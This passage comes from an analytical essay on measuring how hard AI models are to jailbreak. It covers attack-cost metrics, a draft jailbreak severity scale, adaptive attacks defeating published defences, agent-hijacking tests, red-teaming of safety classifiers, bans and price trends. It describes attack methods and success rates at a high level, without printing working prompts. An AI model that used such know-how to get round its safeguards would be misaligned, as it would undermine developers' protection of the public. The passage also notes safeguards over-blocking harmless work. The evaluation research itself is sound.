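| Ready-made templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Rewriting by another AI model | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Search using the model's internal calculations | Half never reached | 189.0 |

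Safety training made the model harder to break with two of the attacks and easier to break with the third. After ten steps, the third attack had succeeded on 36% of requests against the ordinary version and 67% against the safety-trained one. A tester whose tool list included only that attack would have ranked the safety-trained version as easier to break, which is wrong for an attacker using either of the other two.

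An attacker who can choose would use the templates, which are the cheapest method against both versions. Measured with the templates, the safety-trained version is only about 16% harder to break. The simple attack gave the better estimate of the real attack cost here, so adding the most sophisticated attack to a tool list can make a test look more demanding without making it more accurate.

The order was more stable when the researchers tested Tulu 3 at three successive stages of training after its base version. The first-stage version was the hardest to break with all three attacks, and the final one was the easiest. With templates, the computation needed fell from 52.4 to 25.7 trillion operations. Later training evidently undid some of the protection, so a developer who tested an early version and sold the final one would be publishing a grade for a safer product than the one it sold.

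Computation is also an imperfect measure of how well a model resists attack. In the Qwen2.5 family, breaking the model with seven billion parameters took 20 times as much computation as breaking the one with half a billion when the attack used the model's internal calculations, but only 2.8 times as much when it used templates. Much of the 20-fold increase is probably due to size, because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and each attempt against it uses more computation even if its safeguards are no better. Computation also leaves out the attacker's skill and the risk of getting caught, which could matter far more than computation for an attacker who sends requests to a commercial model.

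### Grading the jailbreak instead of the model

None of these measures could have settled the June 2026 dispute over how serious one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the US government's export controls of 12 June to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

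Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

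Anthropic is hardly neutral, and CNAS wrote on 26 June that the jailbreak's severity was still contested. But comparing the jailbroken model with other available tools was the right test, because a jailbreak matters less if it gives an attacker nothing new. Developers also disagree about severity. Gleave said that FAR.AI had reported similar universal jailbreaks to two companies, and that one replied, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap," while the other treated the report as a top priority.

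Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, is an attempt to fix this. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique works for.
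- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to an initial level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Assessors can raise the initial level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while help with a simple attack that appears in common tutorials is CJS-0.

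Like a smartcard rating, the total combines how easy an attack is to find with how easy it is to repeat. A technique that took months of secret work to find but is trivial to use could get the same total as a public technique that takes a lot of skill to use. The first would become much more dangerous once it leaked, so the separate scores are worth publishing alongside the level.

A rating also needs a date, because the same model behavior can provide a different capability gain at different times. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, before any other tool could, the gain would have been high. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

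Under the same rule, a jailbreak of a well-protected model is rated less severe if a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, since attackers could use that one instead. This fairly describes the extra risk from the jailbreak, but it makes ratings harder to compare across models, because a low severity rating can reflect a competitor's poor safeguards as well as the strength of the model's own.

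The Amazon technique would probably have rated CJS-0 or close to it on Anthropic's own evidence, since weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic wrote the scale and is a party to the dispute, so such a favourable rating invites suspicion even if it is right. Three of the four axes that CNAS proposes roughly match Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and discoverability. The fourth is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. CNAS wants US government agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak and judge its severity, so that the developer isn't assessing its own model.

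Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also argues that the scale should belong to an independent standards group. Its author discloses that he is a founding member of one such project. His more interesting argument draws on the history of CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software vulnerabilities on which Anthropic modelled its own. For years US agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix each vulnerability, although research had found that choosing by severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The government has since replaced that rule with one under which agencies also consider whether attackers are exploiting a vulnerability and how exposed the affected system is. The author expects the same problem with jailbreaks, because the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's computer systems than against a customer-service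 chatbot.

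## Do jailbreak test results hold once attackers adapt?

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in its July 2026 test, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found some for GPT-5.6 before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI repaired its safeguards. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks that the model carries out by itself and appeared to leave its hacking skills intact.

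Both findings can be right, because OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch and FAR.AI tested the public version. UK AISI's experts could also see what an ordinary attacker can't, such as the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the immediate verdict of each filter. But like real attackers, they could also change their approach when something failed, which FAR.AI's static attacks didn't allow.

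### From 11% to 81%

A tester can measure how much adaptation matters by attacking the same system twice, first with known attacks and then with new ones made for it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran such a test in January 2025, described in its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It studied agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at an AI agent, for example through an email or website. Agent hijacking poses the same measurement problem as jailbreaks.

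CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that best resisted the attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed attacks for this model, and the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The team developed its attacks on one random set of tasks and tested them on another, so the 81% doesn't come from tailoring each attack to a task. The attacks also worked in three simulated settings that the team hadn't used to develop them, so an attacker might not need to know much about where an agent is deployed.

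This version of Sonnet was much more robust against the older attacks than the previous version, so a buyer comparing the two on the existing test would have seen a large improvement. That improvement may have been real, but a tester would also have to try the new attacks on the older version to find out whether it extended beyond known attacks.

CAISI also found that retrying attacks raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every task had been equally easy, 25 attempts would have brought the average close to 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. A single success rate hides this difference, as it does in MLCommons' grades.

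### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, carried out the largest comparison of this kind in October 2025. For each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only exploited flaws in the automatic marking.

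Despite the near-zero success rates in the original reports, most of the defences gave way to more than 90% of the adapted attacks:

- Two defences that add reminders or markings to the model's instructions held a standard set of attacks to as little as 1%. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- A model trained to resist planted instructions went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of four separate filters let through more than 90% of adapted attacks. The fourth let through 71%.
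- One defence relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. It failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know, and 95% of the time against one who did.

More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in an online competition. Nasr and colleagues compared the people with automated search on a set of cases. The search succeeded in 69% of the cases, and the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

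Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence by itself, while companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI combine several and can also ban accounts, so these percentages are not failure rates for commercial chatbots. The percentages also don't measure what an attack cost. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

The comparison does show that a near-zero score against fixed attacks is very weak evidence of how a defence will perform against adaptive ones. Combining defences doesn't necessarily solve this. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that an off-the-shelf attack never got through their layered defence, while an attack built for that defence succeeded on 71% of requests.

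Leading commercial models do much better than the 12 defences, but they too are more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than to static ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports on four families of automated attack, tried on 7,826 harmful requests. Three AI judges voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most of the attacks, and most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive. Static attacks that disguise the request almost always failed, so a test using only those would have given both models a nearly perfect score.

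### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers" are filters that screen requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published enough about them to follow several rounds of attack and repair. Its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and that participants in a public reward programme found one universal jailbreak. In later tests, Anthropic found two broad types of attack that still got through.

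*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the previous generation with three successors. Paid red-teamers tried to find one technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many marking criteria as an unprotected model's answer. The paper calls a technique a high-risk flaw if it worked on more than five questions. The last column below counts techniques that worked on all eight.

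| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Checks answers together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Adds a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None |
| Production version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

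About 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's production version turned up only one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. The system also flagged fewer requests than the original classifiers, 0.05% compared with 0.38%, in a month-long trial on real traffic, and it needed only a small fraction of the previous generation's computing power. This is good evidence that developers can make safeguards stronger while reducing both the computing power they need and the disruption to users.

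The absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. In the previous generation, red-teamers found about one per 174,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up none about a third of the time. The fall in high-risk flaws is better evidence, but it rests on only 14 flaws across the two versions. If both versions were equally strong, there would still be about a 15% chance that red-teamers would find at most one flaw in the newer one. These estimates treat attempts as independent, but red-teamers learn from their failures. The rewards, the questions and the model behind the classifiers also changed during the series.

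The reward programme's 569,000 attempts on the third version produced no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The "None" in the table therefore reflects who took part in the programme as much as how robust the classifiers are.

In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack needed about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against a filter on requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. Those sums leave out months of development, and the institute used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans.

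UK AISI doesn't say which version of Anthropic's classifiers it attacked, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the January one. Human red-teamers had previously needed more than 3,700 hours to produce a single fully successful attack on the classifiers. The automated attack made more than three times as many queries as all the January red-teamers combined, and it cost less than a good bicycle. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

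The $330 is also about a fortieth of the $14,200 minimum that FAR.AI published five months later for Claude Fable 5 in biology. The two figures can't be compared directly because they come from different tests and perhaps different classifiers. But Timm and colleagues name this attack as an example of the dynamic methods they excluded, so their minimum can't be used to estimate what the attack would cost.

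### How long do experts need?

UK AISI's testing times are the closest thing to a series of adaptive results across models. Davies gave the first two without naming the models, and the others appear in system cards or reports about the institute's work.

| Model | When | UK AISI's time to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | 2025 or earlier | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | 2025 or earlier | More than 7 hours |
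| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 6 hours, for hacking tasks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Reported June 2026 | Hours for single replies, days for long tasks |
| GPT-5.6 | Before its July 2026 release | Often hours, for hacking tasks |

The first two rows show a roughly 40-fold gain, but part of it reflects what the team already knew, because the ten-minute jailbreak was already public. Davies credited targeted work by the companies, such as separate filters and extra training, rather than the models' growing intelligence. In data from a public competition, more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. He also found that, at a single point in time, some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

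The times have not clearly risen since then. One possible reason is that the newer figures for the two GPT models are for hacking, where safeguards may be less mature than in biology. Another is that UK AISI's team has improved. Davies said that every time defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. If safeguards and attackers improve at the same pace, the time needed to break a model will stay flat, even though an attacker from two years ago would find the new models much harder to break.

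The Fable 5 results also show that an hour of testing is not a standard unit. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public reward programme produced no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts, though it did produce two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private programme with 2,000 submissions found nothing. Yet CNAS, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that UK AISI had a jailbreak for single replies within hours.

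CNAS doesn't say whether that jailbreak met Anthropic's definition of universal, and the institute may have had better access than the public. Even so, a certificate reading "withstood 1,000 hours of attack" would have given buyers a poor idea of how Fable 5 would fare against this team. Lock ratings have a similar problem, since one of Reid's helpers cut a chain that Reid could not.

### Does the order of the models survive?

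CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another hijacking competition, which provides the best evidence on whether a ranking still holds once the hours and dollars it was based on are out of date. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model.

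The success rates still ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants were free to adapt, so differences between models don't disappear once attackers stop using a fixed list.

The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that attacks which had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

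Attacks that broke the strongest model in the competition tended to break the weaker ones too, unlike in the earlier example of the hacksaw and the jack, where a new tool reversed the order of two locks. If jailbreaks behave like the competition's attacks, a new one will usually make every model easier to break without completely changing their order, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to grade models.

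These results call for caution because they come from hijacking attacks, and with transfer rates of 44% to 81%, some models could change rank. Nasr and colleagues warn that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Their warning is mainly about research defences, whose designers may have had a particular test in mind, but a commercial developer could also design for a test.

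The competition also doesn't show that a static test would have ranked the models correctly. A Claude model did rank above a Gemini model in FAR.AI's static test, as in the competition, but that test used newer versions of the models and a different kind of attack. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied in FAR.AI's test, and only stronger attacks could separate them.

### Attackers' tools keep improving

An attack listed among the test's tools can become cheaper or more effective after the test, even if nobody changes the product or invents a new technique. A pair of 24-inch bolt croppers cuts about as well today as it did in 2007. But some jailbreak techniques use one AI model to attack another, and these can improve whenever a better attacking model becomes available, even though their entry on the tool list stays the same.

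Suppose a test finds that the cheapest listed attack costs $14,000, and better attacking models then halve that cost every six months. A year later, the same attack would cost $3,500, and the tested model would fall from Strong to Moderate on FAR.AI's scale even though it hadn't changed. The six-month halving time is invented, and no published study seems to have measured the real one for jailbreaks.

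Automated attacks have improved a lot. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues described existing automated methods as slow, expensive and routinely worse than expert humans, although their own versions beat most of the 12 defences. Four months later, UK AISI had an automated attack that worked on Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, and both companies confirmed that they knew of no earlier attack of its kind that had. This shows that attackers' tools can improve suddenly, but the attack took months of human research, so it isn't evidence that smarter AI models will improve those tools without human help.

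Developers also use automation. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at $1 an hour, that would cost $700,000, about 50 times FAR.AI's published minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, to test the best jailbreak it found. With blocking switched off, the jailbreak barely lowered the share of tasks the model completed, from 83.6% to 83.0%. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks.

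UK AISI's experts, meanwhile, kept finding universal jailbreaks in hours. This may be partly because they could see more of the safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't give their success rates on the same benchmark. Still, it would be unwise to treat even a very large automated search as a substitute for skilled people. Against Anthropic's classifiers, however, automation cheaply achieved what people had rarely managed in thousands of hours. Testers therefore seem to need both automated search and skilled people to estimate the cost of an attack realistically.

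### Training to pass the test

A grade can also become less informative because developers get better at the test. Once a tester publishes its attacks, a developer can generate thousands of examples and train its safeguards to recognise them. This raises the score but may hardly change resistance to other attacks.

Nasr and colleagues examined three defences that used this kind of training. Besides the one that went from 2% to 96%, a model trained against jailbreaks failed on every request in a standard test once the attack adapted, and another defence failed in every case they tried. They compare this with earlier research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Generating fresh attacks throughout training helped there, but mainly against the kinds of attack used in training.

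FAR.AI's standard allows developers to fit their safeguards to the test, partly by design. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could generate millions of combinations of its techniques as data for building safeguards. The more than 100 million possible combinations are too many to memorise, but a developer can still train safeguards to recognise the 67 techniques behind them.

Training against the listed methods isn't necessarily a problem for a minimum standard. If careless or inexperienced attackers use those methods, a developer that trains against all of them makes its customers safer. Sold Secure presumably wants lock makers to design locks that resist the tools on its list. But the improved score is misleading if a reader takes it as a measure of resistance in general, including to attackers who know what the standard covers and avoid it.

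Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of an improvement comes from fitting the test. The October 2024 version of Sonnet did well against existing hijacking attacks and badly against new ones. We would expect that result if the model had been trained on the existing attacks, but also if Anthropic had never seen the test, because attacks designed for a particular model usually work better against it than other attacks do.

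A milder form of fitting can happen unintentionally. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges, sensibly using only those from red-teamers whose work had never been part of the training data. But when they combined two classifiers, they chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the same exchanges they used to report the result. The effect was probably small, because equal weights did nearly as well. Human red-teamers also made new attacks on the finished system later, a check that a developer with only the stored exchanges would not have had.

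### Patching and retesting

Unlike lock makers, however, AI developers can repair a product that is already in use. After OpenAI added new measures, the success rate of its best automated attack on GPT-5.6 fell from 10% to zero. Four private red-teaming organisations also spent more than a month on the model from early June 2026, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. Since then, it has kept its automated search running and has kept a team to respond to new jailbreaks.

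A published grade can be too low as well as too high, because a developer may fix a model within days of a failed test. Frequent retesting could keep a jailbreak tier more accurate than any lock grade.

The reply works best for attacks that somebody has already reported. OpenAI's zero is the success rate of one attack after engineers had studied it. OpenAI acknowledges that UK AISI expects further testing to find more jailbreaks like those it has already found. A tester who repeated only the old attacks would measure how well the company had fixed them, and would miss an attacker who had switched to new ones.

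Outside testers may not be able to check whether a developer's fixes work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak UK AISI developed in six hours worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. When the institute tested GPT-5.6, it again found universal jailbreaks for hacking.

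Repairs can also inconvenience honest users. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models, and the company admits that they can interfere with legitimate work. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks looked so ordinary that filters could not catch them without also blocking harmless text more often. Developers therefore have a reason to make each repair as narrow as possible, but narrow repairs are easier for adaptive attackers to get round.

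Broader repairs are possible but may take longer than a patch. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers to read requests and answers together, which dealt with a whole family of disguises at once and cut the rate of high-risk flaws by about half. That version needed 50% more computing power than the previous one, and Anthropic needed two further redesigns to reduce the computing power to a level it considered practical for everyday use.

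## Is the cost of finding a jailbreak the cost an attacker pays?

The speed of a repair also affects how many people can use a jailbreak. Anyone can copy a working jailbreak, whereas a thief who has cut one chain still has to cut the next. If finding a universal jailbreak costs $14,000, about FAR.AI's minimum for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1,000 people use it, the search costs $14 per user.

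In general, let *F* be the cost of finding the jailbreak, *n* the number of people who use it before the developer patches it, and *u* what each of them spends on using it. Then

average cost per user = *F* / *n* + *u*

With a bicycle lock, *n* is 1 unless somebody discovers a class break, such as opening the lock with a ballpoint pen. FAR.AI's dollar figures estimate *F*, so they describe the first attacker's cost much better than the thousandth attacker's.

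The cost of use, *u*, includes skill as well as money. Anthropic's draft severity scale has a score for "ease of weaponization," which assumes the attacker already has the technique. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, while one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. If a jailbreak is hard to use, publishing it helps fewer people.

Some attackers won't share a jailbreak. Someone planning a chemical attack, for example, has good reason to keep it secret, because every extra user makes the developer more likely to notice it. That person pays the full $14,000 unless somebody else has already published a jailbreak that works.

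Published jailbreaks become less useful once developers patch the exact wording, but Timm and colleagues found that the underlying ideas still work in newly written prompts. An attacker can find some of those ideas in about fifteen minutes with an ordinary web search, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. A leaked jailbreak can therefore make the next one easier to find even after the developer blocks the original.

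### How long does a patch take?

Suppose that 20 more people start using the $14,000 jailbreak each day until the developer patches it.

| Days until the patch | Users | Search cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | $350 |
| 18 | 360 | $39 |
| 50 | 1,000 | $14 |

The 18 days in the middle row are the time between the US government's export controls on Fable 5 and Anthropic's announcement of its new classifier. The repair was unusual because Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone, so nobody could use the jailbreak in the meantime, and because Anthropic spent much of the period reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic doesn't say how long the classifier took to build.

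Anthropic has since promised that a team will watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it says it will start putting preliminary measures in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The announcement sets no deadline for less severe jailbreaks.

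Other developers may be much slower to fix a jailbreak. One company told FAR.AI that fixing a universal jailbreak was not on its roadmap. As with a burglar alarm, the time to detect an attack counts as well as the time to react, because a developer starts on a fix only after it learns of the jailbreak. A jailbreak that a few careful people use quietly could last for months.

Patching one jailbreak at a time hardly helps a weakly protected model. In FAR.AI's random search, 6.3% of the combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. If the same share held across the more than 100 million combinations that FAR.AI's tool list allows, there would be over six million universal jailbreaks, although many would be near-duplicates. The developer of such a model needs safeguards that block whole families of attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues,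 2026) gives a similar reason for making broad repairs even to strong safeguards: a single automated search against Anthropic's classifiers produced 135 variants of one attack.

Developers also loosen safeguards after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched the model with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses. Anthropic consulted experts on the changes, and the new rules may be just as hard to get round, but a grade from launch week would describe the old classifier.

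### Bans and identity checks

FAR.AI's formula includes the price of using the model but not the cost of accounts lost to bans, which could matter more than anything in the formula if the model is well protected. The $14,200 minimum corresponds to about 34,000 attempts, nearly all of which would fail. If the developer bans an account after 100 blocked requests, the attacker needs 340 accounts. At $5 each, they add $1,700. If an identity check raises the price of a usable account to $200, they add $68,000, nearly five times the $14,200 minimum.

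These numbers are invented, but they show that bans hurt someone searching for a jailbreak more than someone with a finished copy. Searching means sending thousands of requests that the safeguards catch. Someone with a copy may need only a few requests, which the safeguards don't catch if the jailbreak works. So bans raise *F* much more than *u*. Offline monitoring, in which the developer reviews past use for signs of misuse, can still find the person with the copy, but perhaps only after that person has the answer.

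The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack cost $330, but its accounts were exempt from bans. A criminal would have had to replace banned accounts or search much more slowly, so the same attack would have cost them more.

Identity checks were still limited in mid-2026. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everybody because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It also planned to keep blocking much of professional security testers' work until it could better restrict access to "known good actors".

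Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5 more tightly. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5 and fewer safeguards, but at its June launch Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. An outsider would first have to get into a partner's account, and a jailbreak test doesn't measure how hard that is.

### Attackers can use a different model

A bicycle thief who sees a Gold-rated lock may steal the bicycle next to it instead. This protects the owner of the Gold lock but doesn't reduce the number of thefts. With AI models, most of the people at risk are not the customers who chose the model, so diverting an attacker to another model may protect nobody.

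The price that matters to an attacker is the lowest among the models capable enough for the task. In FAR.AI's chemical tests, that was $102, for Grok 4.5. Even if breaking Anthropic's Fable 5 cost a million dollars, an attacker who could get what they needed from Grok would still pay only $102. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes this argument, concluding that overall security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models within an attacker's reach. But it adds that an attacker who tries several models may give up or attract attention along the way.

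Open-weight models make the problem worse. Once somebody has downloaded a model, the developer can't patch that copy, ban its user or monitor its use. For FAR.AI's own test, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, to write harmful requests and the sample answers on which they based their marking scheme. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because proprietary ones often refused.

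Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Those comparisons use general tests of knowledge, reasoning and user preference, so the gap could differ for weapons or hacking. Still, they suggest that strong safeguards on a new model may limit misuse for about a year before similar abilities are available without them.

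A high tier therefore prevents the most harm on tasks that the protected model can do but poorly protected models can't. Anthropic designs its hacking safeguards to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and it considers finding the rest low-risk. Before the June repair, Anthropic argued that its layers of defence made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use elsewhere. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was among the models that later reproduced the findings in Amazon's report.

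Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". A minor jailbreak may get past the classifier only for requests inside this margin. The attacker has then spent resources on getting help that another model would have given without a jailbreak. A test that counts only broken safeguards would not detect this, although FAR.AI reduces the problem by choosing requests with little legitimate use.

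A tier can still be useful to the company that buys the model. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website wants to know whether people can misuse that chatbot, because the bank may be held responsible for the result. The bank's insurer wants to know the same thing. But a government trying to prevent a chemical attack needs to know how hard it is to jailbreak the least robust model that could help with one, and a certificate for a single model can't show that.

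### Are jailbroken answers any good?

Attackers would have another reason to prefer a weaker model if jailbreaking a strong one spoiled its answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, set out to measure this loss. Checking whether instructions for a weapon are correct is difficult and dangerous, so they made models refuse ordinary questions instead. They told or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse biology or mathematics, and they reworded school mathematics problems in violent terms so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them. Then they tried eight kinds of jailbreak and compared the answers with those of a model that had never refused:

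jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures only the quality of the answers the attacker gets. One technique reduced a large Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 94% to about 8%, while others barely reduced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell by up to 26%. There was no clear connection between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how good the answers were. The largest Llama model lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

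A year later, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that more capable models did lose less accuracy when jailbroken. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Under the strongest automated attack, Opus lost only 2%. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. Their advice is more believable because it rules out an argument that Anthropic could have used to reassure people.

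The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the smaller loss in 2026 may reflect the choice of jailbreaks as well as better models. The techniques with the highest tax in 2025 used another AI model to rewrite the request, which may have changed the question or its context. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, and most of their jailbreaks put the question into a code, which stronger models were better at decoding. The smaller loss may not apply to every developer's models.

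Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and reported the one that scored best. A real attacker without an answer key couldn't be sure of picking that one, and so might lose somewhat more.

Small losses also add up when a task has many steps. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of steps right and a jailbreak lowers this by 7.7%, to about 83%. The chance of getting ten independent steps all right falls from 35% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals carried out a task by itself, and they found an average loss of 40%.

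Even so, a jailbroken strong model can be worth more than a weaker one that answers freely. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five question sets. An attacker with a hard scientific question might therefore prefer to pay for a jailbreak of the best model, which would make that model's safeguards more valuable than the substitution argument alone suggests.

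### What happens when prices fall?

The dollar figure can also change while the attack and the safeguards stay the same. FAR.AI's formula multiplies the number of attempts by the price of each one. If that price fell tenfold, an attacker would still need 34,000 attempts, but the $14,200 minimum would become $1,420, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would drop from Strong to Moderate. After another tenfold fall, the minimum would be $142, and every model in the table would be Weak.

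A general fall in prices would at least preserve the models' ranking. But each developer sets its own prices, and in the cases where FAR.AI found jailbreaks, halving or doubling a model's price would halve or double its measured robustness. Longer answers would also raise measured robustness, because developers charge by the amount of text.

AI prices have been falling very quickly by some measures. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If the price of an attempt fell at the same rate, FAR.AI's two strongest models would drop to Moderate in about five months and to Weak in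 about 16.

The figure shouldn't be used that way, because Roodman and Bye track the *cheapest* model that can reach a score, which may be a different model each time. Somebody trying to break Fable 5 has to send requests to that model and pay Anthropic's price for it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), by a different Zhu, followed the same models over time and found that their listed prices fell by only about 10% a year. At that rate, the $14,200 would still be about $12,800 a year later.

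After adjusting for quality, the same study found that prices roughly halved each year, a much slower fall than Epoch AI estimated. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models that reason at length use more text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. The rate also changes over time. In Roodman and Bye's data, the cost of a given level of performance was falling at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

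Epoch AI's figure is more relevant to an attacker who can switch models. If a new model can do the same work for a thirteenth of the price and is no better protected, the cost of getting that help has fallen 13-fold. The figure also matters for attacks that use a second model to write or score the attempts, because the attacker can replace that model with a cheaper one at any time, although what the attacker pays for the target model would fall much more slowly.

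### Can a bounty supply the price?

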